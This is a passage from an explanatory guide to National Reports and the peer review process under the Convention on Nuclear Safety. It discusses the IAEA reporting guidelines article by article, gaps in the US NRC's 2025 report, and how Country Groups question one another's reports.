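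The guidelines encourage a country that plans to start a nuclear power programme to report on Articles 10 to 19 as well, describing how it regulates or intends to regulate the future plants. If it is planning to build its first plant, it "should" report all the necessary steps it has taken or will take before construction begins, including long-term planning and infrastructure. The guidelines also encourage it to describe peer review missions and what it has done about their findings. Reporting at this stage lets other parties ask whether the regulator has enough staff and legal powers while there is still time to fix any shortfall.

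Croatia has no nuclear power plant on its territory, although its state-owned power company owns half of the Krško plant, just across the border in Slovenia. Slovenia regulates Krško and reports on its design and operation. The guidelines therefore suggest a layout for Croatia's report that is very different from the American one. Croatia still needs chapters on its regulator and legal framework, but it has no national fleet to list and no domestic plant operator to describe alongside the regulator. The chapter on emergencies differs most. The American chapter describes how companies, states and federal agencies would respond to an accident at an American plant, while Croatia has to explain how it would protect its people from an accident in another country.

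The American page counts give a rough idea of the difference in length. The chapters on Articles 7, 8 and 16 take up 42 pages, and those on Articles 9, 10 and 15 take up another 24. Even if Croatia covered all six at the same length, its article chapters would come to 66 pages, less than half the American total.

Croatia may soon have more to report. Serbia Energy's *Croatia proposes draft law to develop civil nuclear energy* describes a government proposal for nuclear power to supply at least 30 per cent of the country's energy mix by 2040. The draft law would set up scientific, regulatory and technical planning but would not authorise construction. If Croatia goes ahead, the advice for countries planning a nuclear programme would apply to its report for the next Review Meeting, in April 2029. Its drafters would then have reason to add chapters on siting, design and operation years before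 it had a reactor.

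## What the guidelines ask under each article

The common layout for a National Report shows drafters where to put information, and the longest part of the reporting guidelines helps them decide what to include by listing examples under each of Articles 6 to 19. For a party that has reported before, it lists about 160 main items. More than a quarter of them are under Article 19, on operation, while Articles 10 and 15 have four each.

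### Duties and suggested contents

The table gives the main duty in each article of the treaty and the main items that the IAEA guidelines suggest.

| Article | Duty in the treaty | Main items for the report |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Existing plants | Review existing plants promptly, make reasonably practicable improvements urgently, and plan to close any plant that cannot reach the necessary level | List of plants, safety issues and events of the last three years, upgrade programmes, shutdown decisions, position on continued operation |
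| 7. Legal framework | Maintain safety rules, licensing, inspection and enforcement | Main laws and regulations, process for revising them, types of licence, public involvement, inspection programmes, experience of enforcement |
| 8. Regulatory body | Give a regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff, and separate it from promoters and users of nuclear energy | Mandate and structure, staff and money over three years, statement of adequacy, place in government, means of assuring independence |
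| 9. Licence holder | Ensure that the licence holder has prime responsibility for safety and meets it | Legal wording, the company's means of meeting its responsibility, the regulator's checks, resources for managing an accident on site |
| 10. Priority to safety | Ensure that organisations in the nuclear field give safety due priority | Safety policies, safety culture programmes, self-assessment, independent assessment, the regulator's own priorities |
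| 11. Money and staff | Ensure adequate money and enough qualified staff throughout a plant's life | Funding for improvements and decommissioning, training, simulators, contractors, national supply of experts |
| 12. Human factors | Take account of what people can and cannot do reliably | Design of plants around their operators, methods of preventing and correcting errors, self-assessment of management |
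| 13. Quality assurance | Run programmes that give confidence in all work important to safety | Management systems, internal audits, audits of suppliers |
| 14. Safety assessment | Assess safety before construction and throughout a plant's life, and verify that the plant still meets its design and national rules | Safety analyses, re-evaluation of hazards, periodic assessments and their results, inspection and testing, management of ageing |
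| 15. Radiation protection | Keep doses as low as reasonably achievable and below national limits | Doses to workers, releases to the environment, monitoring results, steps to reduce exposure |
| 16. Emergencies | Maintain and test emergency plans, and inform the public and neighbouring states | Chain of command, classes of emergency, plans on and off the site, results of exercises, agreements with neighbours |
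| 17. Siting | Evaluate how a site could affect a plant and how the plant could affect people, repeat the evaluation as necessary, and consult neighbours | Protection against floods, earthquakes, aircraft crashes and other hazards, criteria for judging a site, recent re-evaluations |
| 18. Design and construction | Provide defence in depth, proven technology and reliable, manageable operation | Levels of protection at all plants, changes to prevent or limit severe accidents, testing of new technology, design of controls |
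| 19. Operation | Authorise operation after analysis and tests, set limits, follow procedures, report incidents, learn from experience and minimise waste | Commissioning, operating limits, accident procedures, technical support, incident statistics, use of foreign experience, waste on the site |

Much of the list is deliberately repetitive. It includes "regulatory review and control activities" in 20 places, which prompts a party to explain how the regulator checks a subject as well as how companies handle it. Other items are very specific. Under Article 11, for example, a party might discuss how closely its training simulators match the real plant. Under Article 17, it might discuss a tsunami that follows an earthquake, or a mudslide that follows heavy rain. Several of these items reflect the Fukushima accident.

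Article 18 is mainly about defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that no single failure should lead to a serious release of radiation. The guidelines mention protection of the fuel, the primary pressure boundary (the vessel and pipes that hold the reactor's coolant) and the containment, the strong structure around them. The NRC also counts careful design, which makes accidents less likely, and emergency planning, which limits the harm if the physical barriers fail. The layers should be as independent as possible. Two backup pumps, for example, add little protection if they share a power supply or if one flood can disable both.

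The ALARA principle in Article 15 is that radiation doses should be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already within the legal limit. In the United States, the limit for a member of the public is 100 millirem (one millisievert) a year. A plant that exposed its nearest neighbours to 60 millirem a year would comply with the limit, but if an inexpensive filter could halve the dose, ALARA would require the plant to install it. ALARA would not require spending hundreds of millions of dollars to remove the last millirem. The guidelines therefore suggest reporting both compliance with dose limits and the steps that companies take to go below them.

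### Article 8(2): the regulator's independence

Article 8(2) requires appropriate steps to ensure an "effective separation" between the functions of the regulator and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The guidelines suggest three items:

- the regulator's place in the structure of government;
- its obligations to report to parliament, the government or particular ministries;
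- the means of ensuring that separation, and of assuring the regulator's independence when it makes safety decisions.

A regulator can be separate without being independent. It might belong to the environment ministry rather than the energy ministry and still take orders from a prime minister who wants a reactor running before an election. The treaty mentions only separation, so the guidelines' words about independence arguably go beyond the duty, and if they do, the treaty text prevails. Even so, a party that described its ministries in detail but left out how its regulator reaches decisions could expect questions.

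The entry does not specifically mention who can dismiss the head of the regulator, who sets its budget or whether a minister has ever overruled it. These facts would often show more about the regulator's independence than an organisation chart. A party could include them, but the wording does little to encourage this.

### Article 11(1): money for safety

This entry is about the licence holder's money, since the regulator's own budget belongs under Article 8(1). A plant earns money only while it generates electricity, but somebody has to pay for dismantling it and looking after its waste long after it closes. An owner that is short of money may also postpone safety improvements. The treaty therefore requires appropriate steps to ensure adequate financial resources throughout a plant's life. The guidelines suggest that a party report:

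- how licence holders and applicants obtain the money they need for safety, including the principles for financing improvements and for setting money aside for decommissioning, spent fuel and waste;
- a statement on whether the financial provisions are adequate;
- the party's processes for assessing those provisions;
- its arrangements for making money available in a radiological emergency.

A reviewer can use the description of the assessment process to question a government's statement that its companies' funds are adequate. The government should be able to explain who checked the funds and how. But the entry covers only principles and processes, so a party could answer every item without giving the estimated cost of dismantling any plant or the balance of the fund meant to pay for it.

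The American report has relevant material outside its chapter on Article 11. In the chapter on existing plants, the NRC explains that owners must provide reasonable assurance that money for decommissioning will be available. They can pay into a separate fund in advance, build one up over time, or use insurance or a guarantee, among other methods. According to the report's summary, the NRC's independent Inspector General listed overseeing the management of decommissioning funds among the agency's most serious challenges for the 2025 fiscal year. This would give a reviewer good reason to ask for the figures, though it does not prove that any fund is short of money.

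### Article 14(1): safety assessment

For safety assessments before a plant starts up and throughout its life, the guidelines suggest six items:

- national arrangements and requirements for these assessments;
- assessments during licensing, and the safety analysis reports for stages such as siting, design, construction and operation;
- re-evaluations of assumptions about hazards, for example by deterministic and probabilistic methods;
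- periodic assessments of operating plants, with the standards used and illustrations of how new evidence affected them;
- the assessments performed on existing plants and their main results, including significant results for individual plants;
- the regulator's review and control activities.

A deterministic analysis assumes a particular failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and tests whether the plant could withstand it. A probabilistic analysis estimates how likely various chains of failures are to damage the reactor core. An engineer using only the deterministic method might prepare for one dramatic accident and miss a more likely combination of small faults. But a probability estimate depends on data and assumptions that can be wrong, especially for rare events.

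Many countries carry out a periodic safety review, a comprehensive reassessment of a plant, typically every ten years. It covers operating experience, technical developments and the combined effects of ageing. Engineers look at the whole plant together, which helps them spot changes that might each be acceptable alone but worrying in combination, such as a worn cable, an altered pump and a new estimate of flood risk.

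The United States does not carry out periodic safety reviews. The NRC relies on continuous inspection, licence renewal and programmes for particular safety issues, and says that together they achieve the same objectives. For an IAEA peer review mission in 2010, it compared its programmes with the 14 "safety factors" of a periodic review, and the visiting team concluded that they met the intent of such a review. The guidelines allow this argument because they do not set an interval or format for the assessments. A reviewer could still ask when anyone last assessed a particular American plant as a whole, and what they found.

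### Article 19(6): incident reporting

Article 19(6) requires appropriate steps to ensure that licence holders report "incidents significant to safety" to the regulator in a timely manner. The treaty defines neither "significant" nor "timely". The guidelines suggest:

- the national arrangements and requirements for reporting;
- the criteria and procedures for reporting significant incidents and other events, such as near misses and accidents;
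- statistics on significant incidents for the past three years;
- how licence holders and the regulator document and publish events;
- the policy for using the INES scale;
- the regulator's review and control activities.

This is the only entry that uses the word "statistics", and incident statistics are easy to misread. Suppose one country requires a report of every unplanned shutdown, while another requires one only when important safety equipment fails. The first might report 60 incidents and the second six, even if the second country's plants were more dangerous. A rising total could also mean either worse plants or more honest reporting. The criteria therefore matter as much as the count. If they stay the same, the figures can at least show a trend within one country.

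INES, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, gives countries a common way to tell the public how serious an event is. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Events with no safety significance are rated level 0, below the scale. Three Mile Island was a level 5 accident, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were both level 7. The guidelines suggest describing only the policy for using INES, so a party can answer that item without giving the rating of any event. Including the ratings in the three-year statistics would be a small addition that made the statistics much easier for foreign reviewers to interpret.

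### What kind of answer each item needs

The items call for four main kinds of answer, and some call for more than one. Roughly nine in ten call mainly for a description of arrangements.

| Answer | Examples | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of arrangements | Licensing system (Article 7), emergency chain of command (Article 16) | Compare it with published law and ask whether practice matches |
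| Statement of adequacy | The regulator's resources (Article 8(1)), financial provisions for plants (Article 11(1)) | Ask for the figures and the assessment behind it |
| Result or statistic | Doses to workers (Article 15), results of emergency exercises (Article 16), incident statistics (Article 19(6)) | Compare it with national limits and earlier reports |
| Justification of a decision | Why an existing plant is still running (Article 6) | Question the reasons and the evidence for them |

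A description is the easiest kind of answer to write, and it is the hardest to fault because a country can accurately describe a weak system. Some entries address this by pairing a description with a result. Under Article 7(2)(iv), a party might report both the enforcement measures available to its regulator and its experience of using them. The U.S. regulator can punish a company severely, with civil penalties of up to $372,240 per violation per day, but only its enforcement record can show whether it does.

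Only two items, on the regulator's resources and on financial provisions for plants, explicitly call for a statement about adequacy. Such a statement has some value because a named authority has made a claim that others can quote back to it if evidence of a shortage emerges. However, a government is unlikely to say that its regulator has too little money to do its job.

The main example of a decision that a party should justify comes under Article 6. The guidelines say that later reports typically state the party's position on the continued operation of its plants, including any that "do not comply with the obligations" in Articles 10 to 19. The party should explain how it took safety and other considerations into account. This is unusually frank for a diplomatic document, since it allows that a government might acknowledge that a plant falls short and explain why it is still running. The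 government might explain that the country needs the electricity through the winter, that engineers have reduced the most serious risk, and that the plant will close on a set date. Reviewers could then question each reason.

The guidance for a party's first report also mentions justifying a decision to restart a plant. The latest report from the United States, which has reported many times, includes an example. The owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan had certified that the plant was permanently closed, but in 2023 the company Holtec asked for permission to run it again. American regulations have no specific procedure for this. The NRC explains that Holtec still had a licence, so the agency could consider changes to its conditions, and that it approved most of the requests in July 2025. The report's section on restarts explains the legal route clearly but does not describe the condition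 of the reactor or the main repairs it needed, so a reviewer would learn little about why the restart was safe.

### What reviewers can learn without thresholds

None of the items sets a numerical threshold. The only quantities in the lists are three-year periods, in the entries on events at existing plants, the regulator's staff and money, and incident statistics. Like the treaty, the entries on radiation doses and siting leave the values to each country. The items under Article 11 cover ways to judge whether a plant has enough staff, but set no minimum number. When GAO surveyed the parties for a 2010 report, half of those that responded said the lack of performance metrics limited the Convention's usefulness.

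A reviewer can still learn which thresholds a country has chosen and how it performs against them. In its chapter on Article 6, the NRC describes a programme that looks for "precursors", events or faults that could have led to serious damage to a reactor core. An event counts as a precursor if it brings the estimated probability of core damage to at least one in a million, and a fault counts if it raises that probability by at least one in a million. A precursor is "significant" if the probability or the increase is at least one in a thousand.

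By this measure, American plants had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. But emergency diesel generators, which power cooling when the electricity grid fails, were involved in 16 precursors in the last three years, equalling the highest number in the programme's history. The guidelines do not ask for any of these figures. A foreign reviewer learns from the figures what the United States considers a near miss, that the long-term trend is good, and that one important type of backup equipment deserves attention.

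National thresholds are more useful for comparing a country with its own past, and for asking why its regulator chose that threshold, than for ranking countries. Another regulator might use a different threshold, or a computer model that gives lower probabilities for the same fault.

### The American chapter on the regulator

The United States completed its latest National Report in August 2025, during a period of rapid change at its nuclear regulator, so the chapter on Article 8 is a good test of how much information the guidelines can elicit. The table compares the 23-page chapter with all 15 suggested items. "Evidence" means a named law, a figure or another fact that an outsider could check.

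| Suggested item | What the chapter contains | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foundations | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 | Evidence |
| Mandate, mission and tasks | Full mission statement, but no explanation that its wording is new | Evidence, with the recent change missing |
| Authority and responsibilities | Powers over civilian nuclear facilities, with exceptions for military and some government sites | Evidence |
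| Structure | Five-member Commission and the offices below it, but not how many seats were filled | Evidence, with a gap |
| Staff over three years | Plans for recruitment and workforce software, but no staff numbers | Missing |
| Developing competence | Training, mentoring and qualification programmes, but no results | Evidence of programmes, with their effect only asserted |
| Money over three years | $944.1 million for the 2025 fiscal year, with no figure for earlier years | Evidence for one year, with the trend missing |
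| Adequacy of resources | A statement that funds were sufficient on 1 October 2024, with no equivalent for staff | Asserted for money, missing for staff |
| Management system | Internal financial controls and a project management tool still in development, but no account of an overall system | Missing |
| Openness | Public meetings, published documents and detailed figures on their use | Evidence |
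| External technical support | More than 100 research agreements, with partners in more than 30 countries | Evidence |
| Advisory committees | Two committees of outside experts and their roles | Evidence |
| Place in government | An independent agency within the executive branch, and its dealings with other departments, the states and Congress | Evidence |
| Reporting obligations | Oversight committees in Congress and a yearly report on access to information | Evidence |
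| Separation and independence | The legal split from nuclear promotion, limits on dismissing commissioners, and a 2025 executive order | Evidence on the law, with the order's effect missing |

The chapter is strongest on laws and organisation, where a drafter can often reuse text from the previous report. It is much weaker on resources and recent changes, which a reviewer in 2026 would most want to know about. These gaps do not by themselves breach the duty to report.

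The separation of nuclear regulation from promotion has a firm legal basis in the United States. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974, gave regulation to the new NRC and moved promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. NRC commissioners serve five-year terms, and no more than three of the five may belong to the same political party.

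The evidence on independence is more mixed. The NRC discloses that on 18 February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which ended a long-standing exemption for independent regulators. The agency must now submit planned regulations to the White House budget office, and it can't finalise significant ones until that office has reviewed them. The order also directs the chairman to consult the Executive Office of the President regularly and coordinate "policies and priorities" with it. According to the report, the order does not impair powers agencies have by law, and the NRC was "currently evaluating" it six months after it was signed.

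Including the order was candid, but a reviewer could easily miss it. The table of changes at the front of the report describes the relevant section as "Updated to describe independence of the agency", which doesn't mention that the agency had lost an exemption. The same table marks an earlier section, on relations with the executive branch, as unchanged. That section is now out of date, because it still describes contact with the president's office mainly in terms of administration, the budget and national security.

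The chapter also omits a commissioner's dismissal. It states twice that a president may remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In June 2025, two months before the agency finished the report, President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said that the president had done so without cause. Whatever a court might decide about the dismissal, it is directly relevant to how far the legal protection works in practice. Under the guidelines, parties should make clear this difference between rules and their implementation.

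The new mission statement also deserves more explanation. The 2024 ADVANCE Act required the NRC to revise the statement, which now refers to "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of civilian nuclear technology through "efficient and reliable licensing". The statement still begins with protecting public health and safety, and any regulator that grants licences enables plants to operate, so the new wording does not make the NRC a promoter. But the chapter relies on the historical separation of regulation from promotion, so it should have explained how staff are to balance speed against caution. The report's summary mentions that the agency was still preparing guidance on the new mission.

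The chapter's clearest gap is staffing. The guidelines suggest describing how the regulator's human resources developed over the past three years, but the chapter does not give the number of employees, recruits or departures for any year. Most of its section on staff describes plans, including software for matching employees to projects and a target of hiring people in under 80 days.

This matters more because reviewers had already raised the subject. A Challenge they recorded for the United States in 2023 included expanding its hiring capabilities, and the report refers them to this section for the response. The Inspector General also listed recruiting and retaining skilled staff among the agency's most serious challenges. In May 2025 another presidential order, Executive Order 14300, required the NRC to reorganise and cut posts, but allowed some functions, such as licensing new reactors,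 to grow. The chapter does not discuss that order, so a reviewer can't tell whether the agency expected to have more inspectors or fewer.

According to a footnote in the chapter on Article 6, the agency suspended parts of its self-assessment of the Reactor Oversight Process for 2024 and 2025 because the ADVANCE Act required immediate work. This suggests that staff time was limited, although it does not show that inspections of plants suffered. The chapter on Article 8 would have been a natural place to discuss the trade-off.

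The two-sentence budget section states that the agency had enough money on 1 October 2024, the first day of its fiscal year and ten months before it finished the report, and gives a total budget of $944.1 million. Without figures for earlier years, a reader cannot tell whether funding was rising or falling, or whether it kept pace with the growing number of licence applications. A reviewer could look up the earlier budgets, but a stand-alone report should include them.

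An independent check might have filled some of these gaps. But the IAEA's last full peer review mission to the NRC was in 2010, with a follow-up in 2014, and it covered only the regulation of operating reactors. In 2023 reviewers asked the United States to decide on the scope and timing of another mission, and two years later the NRC was still considering it.

For now, other parties have to rely mainly on questions. They could ask for staff numbers in each of the past three years, the number of inspectors among them, and any safety rule that the White House has delayed or changed. The public may wait some time for the answers. NRC's web page *The United States of America National Report* lists the supplement to the 2022 report, *Answers to Questions From the Peer Review By Contracting Parties*, with the date February 2024, which is 11 months after the Review Meeting.

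## Reviewing other states' reports

Parties to the Convention had until 15 December 2025 to submit questions about each other's National Reports. They could, for example, ask the United States for the staff numbers missing from its report. The review begins more than a year and a half before delegates meet in Vienna, and the parties ask most of their questions in writing.

### The timetable

The IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023) set each deadline at a fixed interval before the Review Meeting, and the 2025 revision keeps the same intervals. The dates for the latest cycle come from the IAEA's summary of the April 2026 meeting.

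| Months before the meeting | Step | Latest cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Organisational Meeting, where parties form the Country Groups and elect officers | 5 September 2024 |
| 7.5 | National Reports due | 1 September 2025 |
| 4 | Written questions and comments due | 15 December 2025 |
| 1 | Written answers due | 16 March 2026 |
| 0 | Review Meeting | 13 to 24 April 2026 |

Reviewers had 15 weeks to read the reports and write their questions. Governments then had 13 weeks to answer, which left four weeks for everyone to study the answers. Fifteen weeks is not long for the reading, since the reports from the 37 parties with nuclear plants would alone have come to 5,550 pages if each had kept to the suggested 150. A party that misses the deadline for questions can ask them late only if the country concerned and the chair of its group both agree.

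### Why parties review whole countries

No delegation can study every report closely, so the parties considered two ways to divide the work among groups. Under a "horizontal" division, each group would discuss one subject, such as emergency planning, across every country's report. Under a "vertical" division, each group would discuss the reports of a set of countries in full. The parties chose the vertical division at their first Review Meeting, in 1999.

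One reason not to divide the review among subject groups was the idea of "safety as a whole". A shortage of experienced operators, for example, is more worrying at a plant with ageing equipment and a weak regulator than at a well-run modern one. A group that read only the chapters on staffing could miss the connection. Subject groups would also have repeatedly gone over the same background, such as a country's regulatory system.

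Subject groups would also have been impractical, because every delegation would have needed a representative in each one. Seven such groups in 2026 would have meant seven representatives from each country and up to 98 delegations in each room. Many parties without nuclear plants could hardly have sent that many people. With Country Groups, a small delegation can follow one group and still participate fully.

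The drawback is that no group compares all countries on the same subject. The parties make up for this a little with topical sessions, which are open to everyone. In 2026 they held one on strengthening national regulators, with presentations from Russia, South Korea and China. But a single session on a broad theme does little to replace a systematic comparison of, say, 37 countries' arrangements for inspecting plants.

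### How the 2024 reform changed the groups

Until 2024 the parties ranked countries with plants mainly by how many they had in operation. With six groups, for example, the six largest programmes went into Groups 1 to 6 in that order, the parties drew lots to place the next six, and so on down the list. They distributed countries without plants alphabetically, starting from a random letter. This spread the large programmes evenly, but it also meant the very largest were never in the same group.

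The parties replaced this method at the IAEA's *Third Extraordinary Meeting of the Contracting Parties*, held on 3 and 4 September 2024 to discuss changes to the guidelines, and used the new one at the Organisational Meeting the next day. The current review guidelines, whose Chinese text is the IAEA's *《核安全公约》审议过程细则* (2025), divide parties into four categories:

- Category 1 is for large nuclear programmes.
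- Category 2 is for small programmes, including countries that are still building their first plant.
- Category 3 is for countries with no plant operating or under construction that have declared plans for nuclear power, or that report voluntarily on other civil reactors.
- Category 4 is for countries with no plants and no declared plans that choose to give only the minimum report, on emergency plans under Article 16(3).

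Category 1 and Category 2 differ in the number of reactors operating or under construction, but the guidelines do not set the threshold. The secretariat proposes a category for each party before the Organisational Meeting, and the parties approve the list there.

The draw works like filling in a table with one column for each group. Officials draw names at random from Category 1 and enter them from left to right, starting a new row whenever one is full. When Category 1 runs out, they carry on from the same place with Category 2, then Categories 3 and 4, so each group gets a similar mix of categories. If three of the seven parties with the most reactors operating or under construction land in the same group, the officials restart the draw.

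This redraw rule keeps the largest programmes from clustering in one group, but it still allows two of them to be together. With seven groups, the first 14 names drawn can put no more than two parties in any group, so the rule can apply only if Category 1 has more than 14 members. According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Switzerland* (2026), Group 5 contained both China and the United States, which the old method would have separated. The group also included three other members with nuclear plants (South Africa, Switzerland and Mexico) and nine without any.

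Putting two such large programmes in the same group gives that group more work. The advantage is that China and the United States each had a formal say in the other's review, because a group's members must agree on the findings for each country in it. They would not have had this say under the old ranking.

A party's category depends partly on what it declares, and other parties can question that category. In 2026 one asked why Lithuania had moved from Category 3 to Category 4 although it had an agreement with the United States to consider building small reactors. Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI, replied in *Answers to the Questions posted to Lithuania* (2026) that the country was only studying nuclear power for the period after 2038, and that parliament might decide around 2030. VATESI's reading of the categories is reasonable, although a country could presumably delay its declaration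 to keep its report short.

### The officers

Each group has a chair, a vice-chair, a coordinator and a rapporteur. The parties elect them at the Organisational Meeting and assign them to groups that do not include their own country. In 2026, for example, Olivier Dubois, a commissioner at the French regulator, chaired the group that reviewed Ukraine, Canada, Romania and 11 other countries, while a different group reviewed France.

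The coordinator does most of the preparation. After the deadline for questions, the coordinator sorts the questions on each report by treaty article, looks for common themes, and writes an analysis. The country concerned sees the analysis first so that it can clarify any unclear points, and the whole group receives it two months before the meeting. The coordinator also contacts governments that seem likely to miss a deadline.

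Before the meeting, the rapporteur drafts a Country Review Report on each member of the group, drawing on the National Report, the written questions and comments, and the coordinator's analysis. The drafts are posted on the Convention's secure website two weeks before the meeting, and the rapporteur revises them during the group's discussion. The review guidelines recommend choosing a rapporteur who is tactful, can edit a document live during a session, and is willing to work long hours.

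The chair runs the sessions, which involves reading the reports in advance, knowing the main issues the questions raise, and getting the members to discuss them. About six weeks before the meeting, all the officers meet to agree on a consistent approach, including how much of each session to leave for questions after the country's presentation.

These officers work from what the country has written and from other parties' questions and comments on it. They do not inspect plants or audit regulators, so a review can go little further than the report and the questions allow.

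### How the reporting guidelines help reviewers

The common layout of the National Reports saves time at this stage. A reviewer who finds a gap in a chapter on emergency planning posts a question under Article 16. The coordinator collects it with the other questions on Article 16, the country can pass them all to its emergency specialists, and the group can discuss them together. If each country arranged its report differently, somebody would have to group thousands of questions by hand.

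Reviewers do not always file related questions under the same article. Three of the questions to Lithuania in 2026 concerned a 2023 IAEA peer review mission on radioactive waste. Reviewers filed one as a general question, one under Article 16 and one under Article 19. The coordinator's search for themes matters partly because sorting by article alone would not have grouped these three questions.

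Parties can also comment on a report as a whole, and the review guidelines encourage them to do this for the other members of their own group. They provide a template with three parts:

- General comments. Did the report contain the information needed to understand how the country meets its obligations? Did it give enough detail on what the country is doing to keep improving safety?
- Progress since the last review. Did the report address every earlier Challenge and Suggestion? Has the country met the Challenges, and could it have done more?
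- Proposals for new findings.

Reviewers can answer most of these questions without judging whether a reactor is safe enough, so an engineer from a country with no reactors can answer them almost as well as one from France.

The question about earlier Challenges can be uncomfortable for the state under review. One reviewer reminded Lithuania of a 2023 Challenge to update its national plan for protecting people in a nuclear emergency, and noted that the Challenge should be fully addressed by the end of 2026. VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear regulator, replied that the update was still under way and that several institutions were coordinating it, but did not confirm the date.

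### Written questions in 2026

Parties submitted 5,481 written questions in the latest cycle. Governments answered 5,246 of them on time (nearly 96 per cent), answered 156 late and left 79 unanswered.

Thirty-three parties asked no questions, and the other 65 posted an average of 84 each. Switzerland posted 107 and received 101, all of which it answered on time. VATESI's *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* reports that Lithuania received 53. *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), by the French regulator ASNR, reports that France received more than 240. ASNR also sent questions and comments to more than 80 countries, nearly every party that had submitted a report.

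This is a high response rate for a voluntary exercise between governments, but the figures include polite refusals as well as full explanations.

### What a question can extract

The questions and answers go into a restricted database, but some countries publish their own. Canada's regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, published Canada's for the 2023 Review Meeting in *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) Questions and Answers for Canada*, which names the country that asked each question.

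Some of the best questions ask for the facts behind a reassuring statement. Canada had reported that its regulator, the CNSC, had reviewed its rules and found them suitable for new and disruptive technologies. Singapore, which has no nuclear power plants, asked how long the review had taken, whom the regulator had consulted and whether it had published the results. The CNSC replied that its own staff had done the work over about six months, without consulting outside stakeholders or publishing the results. The conclusion may still have been right, but a reader of the original report could easily have assumed that the process was more open.

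A similar question exposed a gap in Lithuania's requirements. Lithuania's report stated that its regulator, VATESI, had taken several measures to ensure continuous oversight and the safety of nuclear plants during events such as a pandemic or an extreme natural disaster. A reviewer asked for examples of the regulatory requirements. VATESI replied that the measures were meant to keep its own work going, and added that "No specific regulatory requirements for licensees were issued concerning these aspects." The reporting guidelines recommend distinguishing the regulator's actions from those of licence holders, which mattered here because the measures covered only the regulator's work.

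Countries with similar technology can ask more detailed questions. India, which runs reactors of a related design, asked Canada about hydrogen in the pressure tubes of the Bruce plant in Ontario. These tubes hold the fuel and the hot coolant, and too much hydrogen can make the metal brittle. Canada had reported 211 parts per million in one tube, against a licence limit of 120. India asked whether Canada would change its measurement programme, and whether the hydrogen had begun to build up faster after a certain period of operation. The CNSC replied that operators were now taking more samples from the affected parts of the tubes. It had not confirmed when the build-up started, but early modelling suggested about ten years into a tube's life. The answer is useful to any country with similar tubes, whatever it implies about Canada's compliance with the treaty.

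### What an evasive answer looks like

Another reviewer asked VATESI whether it had assessed its own safety culture (the attitudes and habits that affect how seriously an organisation takes safety) and, if so, what the main findings were. VATESI replied that it runs an annual anonymous survey, holds a staff meeting to discuss the results and sends a final report to all employees. It wrote that the overall results were "always very or moderately positive" and that it always identified areas for improvement, but it did not name any of those areas.

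Nothing in this answer is false, and it counts towards the 96 per cent, but it describes procedure, though the reviewer asked about results. The reviewer could ask again in Vienna, but would have to decide whether the question was worth some of the group's limited time.

The wording of a question can make evasion harder. In the 2023 cycle, two countries asked Canada almost the same question about its "vendor design reviews", in which the CNSC examines a reactor design before anyone applies for a licence to build it. Pakistan asked whether Canada could share any major regulatory issues identified in these reviews. The CNSC mentioned no issues in its reply, which said that it advocated transparency, published a summary of each completed review, and could not release the full reports because they were confidential.

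South Korea asked for two examples of problems found in a review, and how the company had resolved each one. The CNSC again cited confidentiality, but this time it described two problems in general terms. In some designs, two shutdown systems relied on the same control rods, so a fault in the rods could have disabled both. The companies either added an independent system or promised further evidence that the design was safe enough. Other companies had classified possible accidents using different frequency thresholds from Canada's, and agreed to change them.

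The same regulator answered both questions under the same confidentiality rules, so it could have given Pakistan these examples too. Different staff may have written the two answers, and one pair of questions is weak evidence. Still, a request for two cases is harder to answer with a general statement than an invitation to share "any" issues.

### A session of a Country Group

In April 2026 the seven groups met in parallel on five days. Seventy-nine countries gave presentations, so each group heard just over two a day on average. No group could have gone through France's 240 questions one by one in that time, so the review relies heavily on the written answers and the coordinator's analysis.

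A session begins with a short presentation by the country under review, which should cover changes in the nuclear programme, progress on earlier Challenges, current difficulties and significant events since the last meeting. Countries that have just joined the Convention can give a fuller introduction. France, for example, presented on Friday 17 April. The regulator's deputy director general, Julien Collet, described the French system, recent developments and the main safety issues. Bernard Le Guen of the power company EDF then gave the operator's view, and the regulator's president, Pierre-Marie Abadie, spoke last.

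The country then answers the main written questions, including those from outside the group, before the discussion opens. The French delegation took questions on improvements to older reactors, the recent reform of nuclear oversight, and the supply of skilled staff. Most countries that presented in 2026 received questions from the floor.

An operator's presence can make the discussion more concrete. In the Swiss session, the company that runs the Leibstadt plant described using robots and drones to inspect areas that people can normally enter only when the reactor is shut down. It also said that 3D printing could help replace spare parts that were becoming hard to find. The group's report on Switzerland adds, however, that Swiss rules do not allow equipment without a nuclear qualification in safety systems.

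A country may also speak throughout the session on a report from another group if it has submitted a substantive written question or comment on that report in advance. Otherwise it may only watch. France used this right to speak in several groups. A country worried about a plant across its border therefore needs only one substantive question to speak in the session on its neighbour's report, even if the draw has put the two countries in different groups.

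The debates are confidential to encourage delegates to speak frankly. Outsiders therefore depend mainly on official summaries and on accounts by participants, who have reasons to present themselves well. The IAEA's summary describes the discussions as "lively and frank", and ASNR reports that other countries commended its participation.

At the end of the session, the group agrees on the text of the rapporteur's draft by consensus. Countries from other groups may comment on points related to their own questions, but only the group's members, including the country under review, decide on the final text.

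## How a Country Group records its findings

The country under review has a say in the final text of its Country Review Report, so it has accepted every criticism in the report. The reports are short. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Sweden* (2026) has eight pages and a glossary, and the Convention's *Country Review Report for Belgium* (2026) has ten pages. Much of each report describes the national programme.

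### From draft to agreed text

Under the review guidelines published by the IAEA, the rapporteur's draft starts from the country's National Report. The draft covers the nuclear programme, progress on earlier Challenges and Suggestions, other safety improvements, planned measures and proposed new findings. Parties may comment on it. The group then checks that the draft reflects the important points of that day's discussion, and should finish it by the end of the session on that country.

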